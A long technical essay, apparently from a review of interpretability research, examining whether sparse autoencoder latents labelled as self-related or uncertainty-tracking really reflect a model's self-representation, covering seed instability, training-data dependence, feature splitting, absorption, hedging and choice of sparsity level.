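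Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. Under a loose matching rule that compared only decoder directions, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. Most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable ones tended to respond to surface details. The word "substring" occurred in 38.9% of their labels and 11.3% of the stable latents' labels. Because unstable latents fire rarely, the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable ones. This still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing the stable latents.

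However, Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents as a group cover nearly the same part of the activation space in every run, so they aren't just noise, but each SAE divides that part up differently. If a latent labelled "AI identity" appeared with only one seed, the model might still represent something in that region, but the boundaries that the label suggests would come from the SAE.

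None of these studies reports separate figures for self-related latents. Even if such latents were stable across seeds, this would rule out only an accident of the starting weights. SAEs with different seeds are trained on the same text, so a latent for a common stock phrase should reappear reliably. Similar latents in neighbouring layers of the *Gemma Scope* collection don't count as a replication, because every SAE in it started from the same seed, as Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose.

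### Web text and chat text

Changing the training text can alter a dictionary more than changing the version of the model does. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* provides the clearest evidence, with preliminary results on Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. The researchers trained one SAE on the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text, and another on LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents and were trained on 400 million tokens with the same settings.

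The test measured how well each SAE could represent refusal. Earlier work had found a direction that largely controls whether a chat model refuses a harmful request. It is the difference between the model's average activations at the end of harmful and harmless instructions. The web-text SAE needed more than 32 latents to approximate this direction better than a single latent from the chat-text SAE did. The chat-text SAE's most relevant latent fired at the end of harmful requests. The web-text SAE's top latents included one that fired on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. Its best match for the refusal direction was a latent that fired on mentions of harm in general, such as the word "bomb".

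The researchers then trained two more SAEs on the base model, the text predictor that the chat model was made from. The base-model SAE trained on conversations represented the chat model's refusal direction better than the chat-model SAE trained on web text. They tested only one small model and trained one SAE per condition, so seed differences could account for part of the gap. But the result fits the loss formula, since harmful requests are far more common in chatbot logs than on the web. The report also cites Anthropic's finding that adding text about bioweapons produced more latents on that topic.

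The same should hold for text about AI. Training a dictionary on conversations in which users ask chatbots about their feelings should produce more latents on that theme, even if the language model stays the same. So the number of self-related latents in a dictionary depends partly on the text used to train it. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which uses SAEs to analyse collections of text, lists this dependence as a limitation because the latents determine which hypotheses a researcher can form.

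A dictionary's training text can also cause it to miss something the model represents. Qwen had a refusal direction, but a researcher with only the web-text dictionary might have concluded that the model had no compact representation of refusal. A search for self-monitoring in a web-text dictionary could fail for the same reason.

### "As an AI language model"

Chatbots have used "As an AI language model" and its variants so often that a latent for this wording could plausibly be mistaken for a self-model. Nobody seems to have tested whether a published self-related latent comes from it, but the steps are easy to work out.

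Suppose the phrase accounts for one token in 2,000 of a chat dataset and one in 2 million of a web dataset. By the loss formula, a latent for it reduces the loss a thousand times as much on the chat dataset. The wording barely changes, so one direction can capture most of what the activations have in common. A labeller who reads the top contexts will find chatbots explaining that they have no feelings or personal opinions, and may well label the latent "AI reflecting on its own nature". As explained earlier, a test on random passages is unlikely to reveal that this label is too broad.

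In this case, the latent would match something the model represents. The phrase makes the next words highly predictable, so recognising it helps a language model predict them. The mistake would be to treat this recognition as self-knowledge.

Another reason for caution is that LmSys-Chat-1M contains answers from many chatbots, so most of its disclaimers come from systems other than Qwen. A latent trained on Qwen's activations for this text would at best represent how chatbots talk about themselves. Claude 3 Sonnet has a latent for the limitations of ChatGPT and other models, which is what one would expect from text of this kind.

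### Applying a base model's SAE to its chat version

Researchers often train an SAE on a base model and then use it on the chat version. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* cites earlier work by the same group that found this usually works. Post-training evidently leaves many of the directions in place, but it can change when a latent fires. For example, a latent that responds to descriptions of harm in the base model may also respond in the chat model to an instruction that the model is about to refuse.

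The label of a self-related latent can therefore be out of date. A latent that fires on fictional robots in the base model might come to fire whenever the chat model speaks as the assistant. If its label came from the base model's top contexts, it would still be "robots in fiction", and a search for self-reference would miss it. If post-training created a new direction, the base model's dictionary would have no latent for it.

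Comparing the base model with the chat model can also help expose a false self-model. If a latent for AI disclaimers fires as strongly when the base model processes a transcript as when the chat model does, it probably tracks the text, since the base model has not been trained to be that assistant. If the latent fires differently in the two models, post-training has changed something about the representation, but further tests would be needed to establish what.

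Stock phrases from chat training can't explain how the latents for known and unknown names arose. Ferrando and colleagues used these latents to steer the chat version of Gemma 2, but the latents came from SAEs trained on the base version.

### The surface-token test

Reasoning raises the same problem as self-reflection, because models tend to use certain words when they reason. Several studies had identified "reasoning" latents by comparing step-by-step reasoning with ordinary text. Ma and colleagues tested whether such latents respond to the reasoning or to those words.

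For each combination of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 latents whose activity differed most between the two kinds of text. They found the tokens that most strongly activated each latent, inserted a few of them into ordinary web text, and measured how much the latent's activation rose. Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the latents responded to the inserted tokens.

That range includes effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations. Ma and colleagues also tried several ways of inserting the tokens and classified each latent by its strongest response, which makes a small effect more likely to count. In their main experiments, on two Gemma 3 models and a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the tokens alone had a large effect, of 0.8 standard deviations or more, on 23% to 66% of the supposed reasoning latents.

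They then examined 248 of the latents that had not responded to inserted tokens. Gemini 3 Pro proposed an explanation for each latent and tested whether the latent tracked reasoning. It had up to ten rounds to write text without reasoning that raised the latent's activation above half of its usual maximum, and to reword real reasoning so that the activation fell below 5% of that maximum. None of the 248 latents passed. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to the formal style of a textbook solution.

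None of the 248 latents passed, perhaps partly because the test is hard. Ten rounds of searching would probably find some odd exception for many useful latents, and a latent that passed would help show what the test can detect. Ma and colleagues also note that reasoning could be spread over many latents or mixed with cues in one, so their results don't show that the models lack representations of reasoning. Most searches for self-related latents start from a large difference in activation between two sets of text, which these results show is poor evidence for what a latent represents.

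### A proposed version for self-reflection

The same test could be run on a latent with a label like "AI self-reflection", which appears in Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. This version of the test is a proposal and has no results.

A researcher would collect the tokens that activate the latent most strongly in passages where the model discusses itself, and insert them into unrelated text such as recipes and weather reports. A large rise in the latent's activation would suggest that it responds to wording. The researcher would then write passages that use the same wording without self-reflection, such as a person joking that "as an AI language model" they can't do the dishes. The researcher would also rewrite the model's statements about itself without the usual vocabulary. For example, "Nothing from this conversation will stay with me tomorrow" is about the speaker's memory but contains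 no word for AI.

The original test needs one change for self-reflection, which depends on who is speaking. If the researcher inserts "As an AI language model" into the model's own answer, the phrase may lead the model to represent itself, so a latent that activates there could be responding to either the words or the self-representation. The researcher should therefore insert the words into text that clearly belongs to someone else, and should present the same statement once as the model's own and once as a quotation from another chatbot.

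The table gives the expected results for three kinds of latent.

| Input | Latent for a stock phrase | Latent for AI as a topic | Self-referential latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recipe with "as an AI language model" inserted | Fires | May fire | Silent |
| A rival chatbot's disclaimer, quoted in a news story | Fires | Fires | Silent |
| A robot in a novel wonders whether it is alive | Silent | Fires | Silent |
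| The model describes its own limits in unusual words | Silent | May fire | Fires |

This test wouldn't suit metacognitive latents, which may have nothing to do with words about AI. The closest equivalent for them is to change the subject matter and keep the model's state of knowledge the same. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* did something similar for "answerability", a model's ability to recognise whether a question can be answered. Latents from Gemma 2 that worked on one dataset transferred inconsistently to others. That could happen if they had picked up cues specific to each dataset, such as a typical phrasing of unanswerable questions.

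### Are the latents at fault, or the scores?

A defender of SAEs can accept the random-network results but deny that they count against the latents. Multiplying a sparse mixture of word directions by a random matrix gives another sparse mixture with different directions. Heap and colleagues make this point themselves, and show with small artificial examples that random networks can preserve sparse structure and may even sharpen it. An SAE that finds single-word latents in a random network is then correctly describing structure that is there. The flaw is in the score, which is high for both simple and sophisticated latents.

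This reply has good support. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* points out that label scores are purely correlational and may miss the latent's effect on the model. A different measure, the spread over tokens, did separate trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess-playing models, where SAEs extracted meaningful structure much better from trained networks than from random ones. Korznikov and colleagues likewise present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs and don't reject the method.

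Some latents also have measurable functions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed single latents from Gemma 2 2B in many contexts and recorded how the scores for possible next tokens changed. Some latents were associated with stored facts, such as the country a city is in, and others with operations on the prompt, such as finding an earlier sequence of words and copying what came after it. The researchers identified only four or five latents in each SAE for that copying task.

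Few latents of either kind pushed the output in one consistent direction. The effects of fact-related latents usually varied along several directions, and those of operation-related latents were mostly scattered. Scattered effects make sense for copying, since the right output depends on which word the model has to copy. A latent that helped check whether recall had succeeded might behave the same way, raising the probability of "Paris" in one context and "I don't know" in another. If so, failing to steer the model consistently would not prove that the latent was an artifact.

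A latent's effect on the output doesn't prove that its label is right. Removing a latent for the phrase "As an AI language model" would change the words that follow the phrase. In tests by Korznikov and colleagues, even SAEs with fixed random decoders allowed a fair amount of targeted editing. To support a claim about self-representation, the effect has to depend on whether the content concerns the model itself when the wording is held constant.

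## Do many self-related latents show one self-model, several or none?

The number of self-related latents in a dictionary depends on its training text and on its width, because feature splitting in wider dictionaries replaces one latent with several narrower ones. Templeton and colleagues listed six latents of Claude 3 Sonnet under "Representations of Self", but we can't tell from that number whether the model has one self-model, six or none.

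### How one latent becomes several

Bricken and colleagues give an example involving base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters and digits. Their SAE with 512 latents had one base64 latent, which seemed to fire on every token of such strings. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three. One fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The third fired on strings that decode to ordinary text, a pattern the researchers didn't notice at first. The SAE with 16,384 latents had many more.

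They suggested that the model represents many similar features in nearby directions. A small dictionary has too few latents to give each feature its own, so it learns one that roughly covers the group, and a larger dictionary separates them. They conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would learn an idealized set of "true features". The choice of width would then matter fairly little, because a small dictionary would summarize a large one. But when they followed latents for mathematics and physics text from one width to the next, some latents merged as well as split.

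Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, detect splits with k-sparse probing. They train a linear probe on all the latents, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero. They then keep the k latents with the largest weights, train a new probe on those alone, and compute its F1 score:

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

Precision, P, is the share of the probe's positive answers that are right, and recall, R, is the share of true cases it catches. If letting the probe use one more latent raises F1 by more than 0.03, that counts as a split.

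They applied this to the first letters of words in Gemma 2 2B. For words starting with L, adding a second latent clearly raised the score, because one latent fired on lowercase "l" and the other on capital "L". For N, a second latent made hardly any difference. Splits were more common in SAEs with a lower L0.

The researcher chooses the probe's category, though. If the category combined Korean text, Polish surnames and whaling, a probe with three latents would do far better than a probe with one, but that wouldn't show that a single concept had split three ways. First-letter categories avoid this problem because the model can name a word's first letter when prompted. "Text in which the model speaks of itself" may or may not be a category that the model uses.

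### Is there a right width?

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether an SAE with the right number of latents would find a canonical set, meaning one that is unique, complete and atomic (its members don't break down into smaller parts). They compared eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, and two from the Gemma Scope collection.

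Their first method, stitching, inserts a latent from a wider SAE into a narrower one. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent carries information that the narrower SAE lacked. If the error rises, the combined SAE represents the same thing twice, and the new latent should replace its counterparts in the narrower SAE. Testing every combination would take too long, so the researchers sorted the wider SAE's latents by how closely their decoder directions matched any in the narrower SAE.

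The second-smallest SAE had 1,536 latents, and 657 of them had no close match among the 768 in the smallest. One of these fired on "make sure". On text that activated it, squared error rose by 0.59 in the smaller SAE and by 0.29 in the larger one. Smaller SAEs are therefore incomplete, and some latents in larger SAEs are new rather than pieces of latents from smaller ones.

Other latents in the wider SAEs resembled several latents in the narrower one at once. Leask and colleagues explain this with an example of coloured shapes. An SAE with six latents, one for each of three colours and three shapes, needs two active latents to represent a blue square. An SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination, so it needs only one active latent. The sparsity penalty therefore favours a "blue square" latent even if the model represents only colours and shapes.

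To look for such combinations, they trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only the labels of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time.

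The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein latent may also contain something specific to Einstein. The meta-SAE is also a sparse autoencoder, so its parts may not be atomic either. The experiment is good evidence that many latents in wide dictionaries are combinations, but weaker evidence for any particular list of components. Leask and colleagues studied two fairly small language models, and none of their SAEs was as large as Anthropic's. They advise choosing the width to suit the task, and if that's right, no width gives the correct number of self-related latents.

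### Features with more than one dimension

The features discussed so far each have a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that need more than one. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its coordinates separates it into parts that vary independently or never occur together. A feature for latitude and longitude might separate into parts that vary independently, and one for dog breeds into parts that never occur together. The days of the week seem to be irreducible. In GPT-2, they lie in calendar order around a circle.

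Two directions define the plane of that circle, but rebuilding a day from them generally takes two active latents. The sparsity penalty therefore favors learning many latents, each pointing at its own part of the circle. Engels and colleagues recovered the circle by grouping latents with similar decoder directions and rebuilding the activations from one group at a time.

Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circle. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B can often complete sentences such as "Two days from Monday is". The researchers moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and set everything outside the circle to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 has the circle too, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, so a model can have such a structure without being able to use it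 for an obvious task. The researchers found few other clear examples and don't know whether that is because of their method or the models.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found similar curved structures, or manifolds, for temperature, colour and age in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained five types of SAE, including Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries of several widths. On average, the SAEs needed many more latents to rebuild a structure than it had dimensions. Each latent covered part of the structure, and these parts overlapped. Among the latents for calendar years, some fired on every year with the same last digit, while others carried information about the decade.

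Bhalla and colleagues think this could also explain why SAEs with different seeds learn different latents, since there are many ways to tile the same surface. Gerasimov and colleagues' results on unstable latents fit this explanation.

### An invented example

None of these studies measured splitting in self-related latents, so this example is invented. A small dictionary has one latent that fires whenever the model talks about itself. A larger dictionary has three latents instead, one each for denying feelings, naming its maker and apologising for an error.

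Suppose the three kinds of passage are equally common and their activations share one direction, with strength 1. Each kind also has its own direction, with strength 0.5, at right angles to all the others. The table compares three dictionaries without the shrinkage that the sparsity penalty causes.

| Dictionary | Squared error | Active latents per token | Sum of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general latent | 0.17 | 1 | 1.04 |
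| The shared direction plus three specific ones | 0 | 2 | 1.50 |
| Three narrow latents | 0 | 1 | 1.12 |

The dictionary in the last row rebuilds the activations perfectly with one latent per token, because each narrow latent's direction already includes the shared part. Given enough latents, training will tend to favour it over the second row. The general latent then disappears, although the shared direction is as strong in the model as before. (In absorption, a related effect, the general latent survives but stays silent on some cases.)

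The calculation is the same whatever the shared direction represents. If it represents this model, the three latents are parts of one self-representation. If it represents chatbots in general, or just the assistant's turn in a conversation, the latents reflect three habits of chatbot talk. "Apologises for an error" might even combine a latent for apologies with one for the assistant's turn, as "blue square" combines "blue" and "square".

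Finding more self-related latents wouldn't show whether the model has one self-model, several or none. An even wider SAE might have thirty, but training it wouldn't make the model's self-representation any richer, just as training a bigger SAE on GPT-2 doesn't teach GPT-2 more about base64. Thirty latents also wouldn't show that the self-representation is fragmented, since all thirty could contain the same direction.

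### Narrow latents with grand labels

The top contexts of a "names its maker" latent would show the model saying which company trained it, and a labeller might well call the latent "the model's sense of its own origins" or simply "self-identity". Suppose it fires on 5% of the passages in which the model speaks of itself and nowhere else. As a detector of self-reference, it has perfect precision but only 5% recall, so its F1 is about 0.10. The usual label tests would probably miss the low recall, as they would for a latent that fires on "as an AI language model".

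Wider dictionaries increase this risk because they contain more fragments, each with its own label, so a researcher looking for the most striking label has more to choose from. Bhalla and colleagues warn that a latent viewed apart from its group can suggest a meaning it doesn't have. For example, a latent for years ending in 9 could have 1929, 1939 and 1989 among its top contexts, and a labeller might mistake it for a latent about historical turning points.

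### A self-model in pieces

A researcher can also make the opposite mistake and overlook a representation that several latents share. Each weekday latent seems only to detect the name of a day, and you can't tell from the labels that Mistral uses the circle these latents form to do arithmetic. Someone reading the labels "denies feelings", "names its maker" and "apologises for an error" might likewise dismiss them as three stock replies, even if all three depended on one representation of the model. Ablating the latents one at a time wouldn't correct the mistake, since each ablation affects only one kind of passage, which is a reason to steer related latents together.

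The researcher first has to work out which latents belong together, and similarity between their decoder directions isn't a reliable guide. Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures on latents for colours, days and temperature. Decoder similarity failed to separate the three groups, while measures based on which latents fire together did best. The test was small, with three latents per group. It may not contradict Engels and colleagues, who found the weekday circle using similar directions, but it suggests that their method would miss other structures.

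Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, give a formula for the interaction between two latents in a reconstruction:

I = ρπM

Here ρ is the overlap between the latents' directions, π is how often they fire together, and M is the average product of their activations when they do. In the invented example, any two of the narrow latents have an overlap of 0.8 but never fire on the same token, so I is zero. One would expect this pattern from fragments of a split latent.

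Bhalla and colleagues use the Ising model, a statistical model from physics, to find latents that fire together less often than expected from their individual firing rates. This takes a lot of text when the latents are rare. If two unrelated latents each fire on one token in 10,000, they will coincide by chance only about once in 100 million tokens, so finding no overlap in a smaller sample is little evidence that they are related. A search for fragments of a self-representation would need a lot of text in which the model refers to itself.

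With their method, Bhalla and colleagues also found a group of latents for "epistemic uncertainty", which represents how imprecise the measurements in a scientific text are. The term sounds like metacognition, but they don't claim that the group tracks the model's own uncertainty.

Even when latents form a neat shape, the shape can be misleading. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the space between neighbouring days on the circle is meaningful. When they moved an early-layer activation of Llama 3.1 8B steadily around the circle, the model's output changed little near each day and quickly in between.

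Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifts the activation towards Sunday, which suggested that the circle represents continuous time. Gupta and colleagues saw such shifts too, but phrases like "very rainy" produced shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for a train by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push along a direction that tracked early and late, but lay outside the circle, changed the prediction by one to two hours. When a prompt was ambiguous between two days, the activation moved towards the centre of the circle instead of into the gap between the days.

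Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that continuous concepts may behave differently from weekdays, which are discrete. Still, a curve drawn through three self-related latents is not enough to establish a continuous self-model. The researcher would also need to find inputs that fall between the latents and show that the model treats them as intermediate.

### Could the hierarchy be real?

A defender of wide dictionaries could argue that splitting reveals how the model organises information, with specific features grouped under general ones. Bricken and colleagues have some evidence for this. Their smallest SAE had a latent for "the" in mathematical writing, which made words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to come next. In a wider SAE, a narrower latent for machine-learning text made "dataset" and "classifier" more likely.

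The base64 latent for digits also makes sense. The tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) joins neighbouring digits, so a single digit is rarely followed by another, and the latent lowers the scores of digits as the next token. These splits follow distinctions that help the model predict text. Chanin and colleagues likewise don't think splitting is necessarily a problem, since the pieces are easy to identify and either the broad latent or the narrower ones may be more useful.

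Different predictions are weaker evidence when the latents are self-related. A "names its maker" latent would make company names more likely whether or not the model represents itself. Such differences support the specific latents, but they don't show whether those latents share a parent or, if they do, whether the parent is about this model. A researcher has to study the shared direction to find out.

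One proposed test, which has no results yet, would estimate the shared direction from two kinds of passage, such as denials of feelings and statements about the maker. Activation along this direction should then be high on a third kind of passage not used in the estimate, such as the model's apologies for its own errors, and low when the model quotes a rival chatbot's apology.

The researcher would next change the shared direction within its normal range. If it belongs to a real parent feature, all three behaviours should shift, and so should a fourth, such as whether the model identifies an earlier reply in the conversation as its own. Changing only the specific part of one fragment should affect only the behaviour linked to that fragment. The shared direction should also reappear in SAEs with other widths and seeds, even if they divide it among different latents.

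If each behaviour responds only to its own specific part, the model has several separate habits of talking about itself. If the shared direction passes every test, the latents are fragments of one self-referential representation. That representation could still consist entirely of learned facts about the assistant, such as its name and maker, and contain no information about the model's own processing.

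## Can a self-monitoring latent stay silent while the model monitors itself?

When a general latent splits completely, it disappears from the wider dictionary, and a researcher can see that it's gone. Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent is still there, has a convincing label and fires on many of the cases it should, but not all. If the latent represents the model's uncertainty, a researcher could easily conclude that the model is confident when the latent doesn't fire.

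### The letter S and the word "short"

Chanin and colleagues identified absorption by studying first letters. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few worked examples followed by a prompt such as "dog has the first letter:". For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the residual stream at the word itself, then looked for the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's.

In one SAE with about 16,000 latents, the latent closest to the S probe had an F1 score of 0.81 and seemed to mean "starts with S". But it didn't fire on "short", although the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. A latent for the word "short" fired instead.

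Ablation showed that this second latent carried the information about the first letter. Removing it lowered the model's score for "S", relative to other letters, far more than removing any other latent did. This large effect disappeared when the researchers deleted the part of the latent's direction that lay along the S probe and repeated the ablation. The "short" latent's cosine similarity with the probe was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction.

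A labeller who saw only the top contexts would call these latents "starts with S" and "the word 'short'". Both labels sound right, but they would lead a researcher to think that the model doesn't represent the first letter of "short".

### The absorption rate

To measure how often this happens, Chanin and colleagues first find the main latent or latents for a letter with k-sparse probing. This keeps ordinary splits from counting as failures. They then collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent. A word counts as absorbed if ablating one other latent affects the spelling score by at least 1.0 more than ablating any other, and if that latent's direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe. The absorption rate is

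absorbed words / words with that letter that the probe classifies correctly

The absorption rate rose with the SAE's width and sparsity, and absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones. First-letter latents in SAEs with a low L0 tended to be right when they fired but missed many words, while those in SAEs with a high L0 tended to miss fewer words but fire wrongly more often. So a latent's silence is especially weak evidence that the feature is absent when the SAE is wide and sparse.

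The measured absorption rate is probably too low. It excludes words where several latents share the absorbed content or where the main latent fires weakly instead of going silent. The method also can't detect absorption in the later layers of Gemma 2 2B, because attention moves the first-letter information to the end of the prompt around layer 18, and ablating a latent at the word itself has little effect after that. The same problem could arise with failed recall if the model detects the failure at a name and later moves that information to where it begins its answer.

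Chanin and colleagues describe an alternative that would work in every layer. It measures how much each latent contributes along the probe's direction, but it does not provide the evidence that the model uses that contribution.

### Why training produces the gap

Suppose a general feature has direction p and a specific feature has direction c, where p and c have length 1 and are at right angles. The specific feature never occurs without the general one, just as the word "short" never occurs without an initial S. When both are present at strength 1, the activation is p + c. An SAE with one latent for each feature rebuilds p + c exactly by setting both latents to 1, so the sparsity penalty is 2λ.

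The SAE can do better by changing the specific latent's decoder direction to (p + c)/√2, which also has length 1. That latent now rebuilds p + c by itself when it fires at √2, or about 1.41. The reconstruction is just as good, and the penalty falls to 1.41λ. The general latent has to stay at zero here, or the reconstruction would contain too much of p. It does so by reading the direction p − c:

p alone: p · (p − c) = 1

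p and c together: (p + c) · (p − c) = 1 − 1 = 0

The general latent still works perfectly when p occurs alone, and it gives zero exactly when both features are present.

Training can reach this solution gradually. Let the specific latent's decoder point along c + δp, scaled to length 1, and let the general latent read p − δc. The reconstruction stays exact for every δ from 0 to 1, and the activations on p + c add up to

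√(1 + δ²) + 1 − δ

The sum is 2 when δ is 0, about 1.62 when δ is 0.5 and 1.41 when δ is 1. It falls all the way, so each small step towards absorption lowers the loss. (Chanin and colleagues prove a version of this in which the decoder direction can grow longer, so their sum falls from 2 to 1.)

TopK SAEs don't have this penalty, but absorption frees one of their k places for another latent, which improves the reconstruction. In a small artificial example, Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in a BatchTopK SAE.

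Absorption is often partial when features vary in strength or don't always occur together. In another artificial example, the general feature's strength varied a little. The general latent fired at only 0.22 when both features were at strength 1, and didn't fire at all when the general feature fell to 0.75. In a further example, the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, and the general latent fired at 0.67 when both were present.

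### A latent for "I am uncertain"

Suppose p represents the model's uncertainty about its answer and the SAE has a latent for p. A feature for the topic of medicine doesn't meet the condition in the derivation, because a model can answer many medical questions confidently. A narrower feature, such as one for being unsure about a drug dose or the date of a battle, does meet it.

Even if the model has no such narrow features, an SAE with a wide dictionary could still learn narrow latents. Like the "blue square" latent, a latent for medicine and uncertainty together can replace two activations of 1 with one of 1.41. This requires a third latent, so it is more likely in a dictionary with spare latents. The general latent would again learn to stay silent on the combination.

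Suppose a model is uncertain about 1,000 questions: 400 on medicine, 300 on dates and 300 on other subjects, such as songs and athletes. If topic-specific latents have fully absorbed the first two groups, the general latent fires on only the last 300 questions, so its recall is 30%. A researcher who used this latent to detect self-monitoring would report that the model monitors its uncertainty about songs and athletes but not about medicine or dates. This worrying conclusion would be false, because p is equally strong in all 1,000 cases.

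Ablating the general latent would seem to confirm the mistake, because the latent is already at zero on the medical questions and removing it changes nothing. The researcher might conclude that the model doesn't use uncertainty when it answers those questions.

Such interventions can have uneven effects. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the first letter that Gemma named for a word by turning off the latent for the correct letter and turning on the one for a different letter. In the best SAEs, this intervention often worked on average, but it completely changed the answer for some words and had no effect on others. Absorption could produce this pattern, though the experiment doesn't isolate it as the cause.

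In the uncertainty example, the SAE's reconstruction still contains the signal. The topic-specific latent fires at 1.41, and its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with p, so it contributes 1.41 × 0.71 ≈ 1 along p. A researcher could recover the uncertainty signal by adding up every latent's contribution along p. But this requires an independent estimate of p, such as a probe, and a researcher with a good probe for uncertainty doesn't need the SAE to detect it.

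This is only a guess, but absorption might also help explain why Gemma's unknown-name latent accounts for so little of the model's tendency to decline. Latents for particular kinds of name could account for some of the rest.

### A topic latent that changes self-reports

The merged latent can also lead a researcher to see self-monitoring in the wrong place. Suppose its top contexts are questions about drug doses, so it gets the label "medication dosages". If a researcher steers the model by adding this latent's direction at strength 10, this also adds about 7.1 units of uncertainty, because the direction's cosine similarity with p is 0.71. The model may then say it is unsure about subjects unrelated to medicine.

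The steering could work entirely through the general uncertainty feature, and the medical part of the direction may do nothing, so the researcher can't yet conclude that the model's representation of drug doses helps it monitor itself. A cosine similarity as low as 0.12 doesn't rule this out, because a latent that fires strongly can still add a lot of p, as the "short" latent shows. The researcher could check by removing the p component from the direction, much as Chanin and colleagues did before their second ablation, and then steering again.

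This kind of latent is misleading about what controls the self-report but accurate about when the model is uncertain. In the idealised case, it fires only when p is present.

### Uncertainty that the model doesn't have

A latent can also contain a component of uncertainty that is often wrong. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show how this happens, which they call feature hedging, when an SAE has too few latents to represent two correlated features separately. Mixing the features in one latent lowers the squared error, so training favours the mixture, even though the latent would ideally represent only one of them.

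Their simplest example has one latent and two features. The first feature occurs on 25% of inputs, and the second occurs on a fifth of those and nowhere else. The trained latent points mostly along the first feature, but its similarity to the second is about a quarter of its similarity to the first.

A short calculation gives nearly the same answer. Without a sparsity penalty, the best direction is the first feature plus 0.24 times the second, which lowers the average squared error from 0.050 to 0.038. If the first feature is "medical question" and the second is "uncertain", the latent will also fire on medical questions that the model can answer confidently. Its reconstruction of those activations will include the "uncertain" feature at a strength of about 0.22, although the feature is absent from the activations.

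Real uncertainty isn't limited to medicine, so the researchers' tests of looser correlations are more relevant. When the second feature also occurred without the first, the latent still mixed the two if the sparsity penalty was low, but not if it was high. When the features tended not to occur together, the latent gained a negative component of the second, and raising the penalty didn't prevent this. A model is seldom unsure about simple sums, so a latent for them could likewise contain a negative component of uncertainty. Steering with that latent might then make the model sound more confident about everything.

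To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued its training. If the old latents had mixed in features that the new ones now represented, the old latents' directions should move as they lost those components. The researchers compared the old latents with those of a copy that received the same extra training but no new latents, and subtracted the movement expected from random directions.

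In one such experiment, the single added latent responded to links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of this component responded to "rel", an attribute of such links.

On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much worse in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536, the largest width tested. Narrowing an SAE to reduce absorption therefore makes hedging worse.

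### Choosing the wrong L0

Even an SAE with enough latents will mix features if too few latents can be active at a time. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) demonstrates this on artificial data with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true feature directions had an error of 4.88 at the same L0. Training therefore favours the wrong dictionary, and so would a researcher who compared the two by reconstruction error.

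All the latents were affected when L0 was too low. Setting L0 too high also caused mixing, but many latents were still correct.

Nobody knows the right L0 for a real language model. In tests on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, latents were best at recognising concepts when L0 was about 200, while many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this partly explains why steering with SAE latents often gives disappointing results. Steering along one latent's direction may change several features at once, in combinations the model never encountered during training. If one of those features is uncertainty, steering with a latent for a correlated topic could change the model's reports of its own confidence.

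The figure of 200 may not suit every latent. In the absorption study, first-letter latents had the best F1 scores at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones, and the best value varied by letter. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found signs that the same L0 can be too low for some latents and too high for others. A researcher therefore can't tell from a dictionary's L0 whether its uncertainty latent is clean.

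### Do latents fire on new examples?

Absorption is only one reason a latent might miss cases that fit its label. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured such misses regardless of cause. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activated a latent and asked it to write ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. They didn't give GPT-4.1-mini the label, so a bad label couldn't lower the score.

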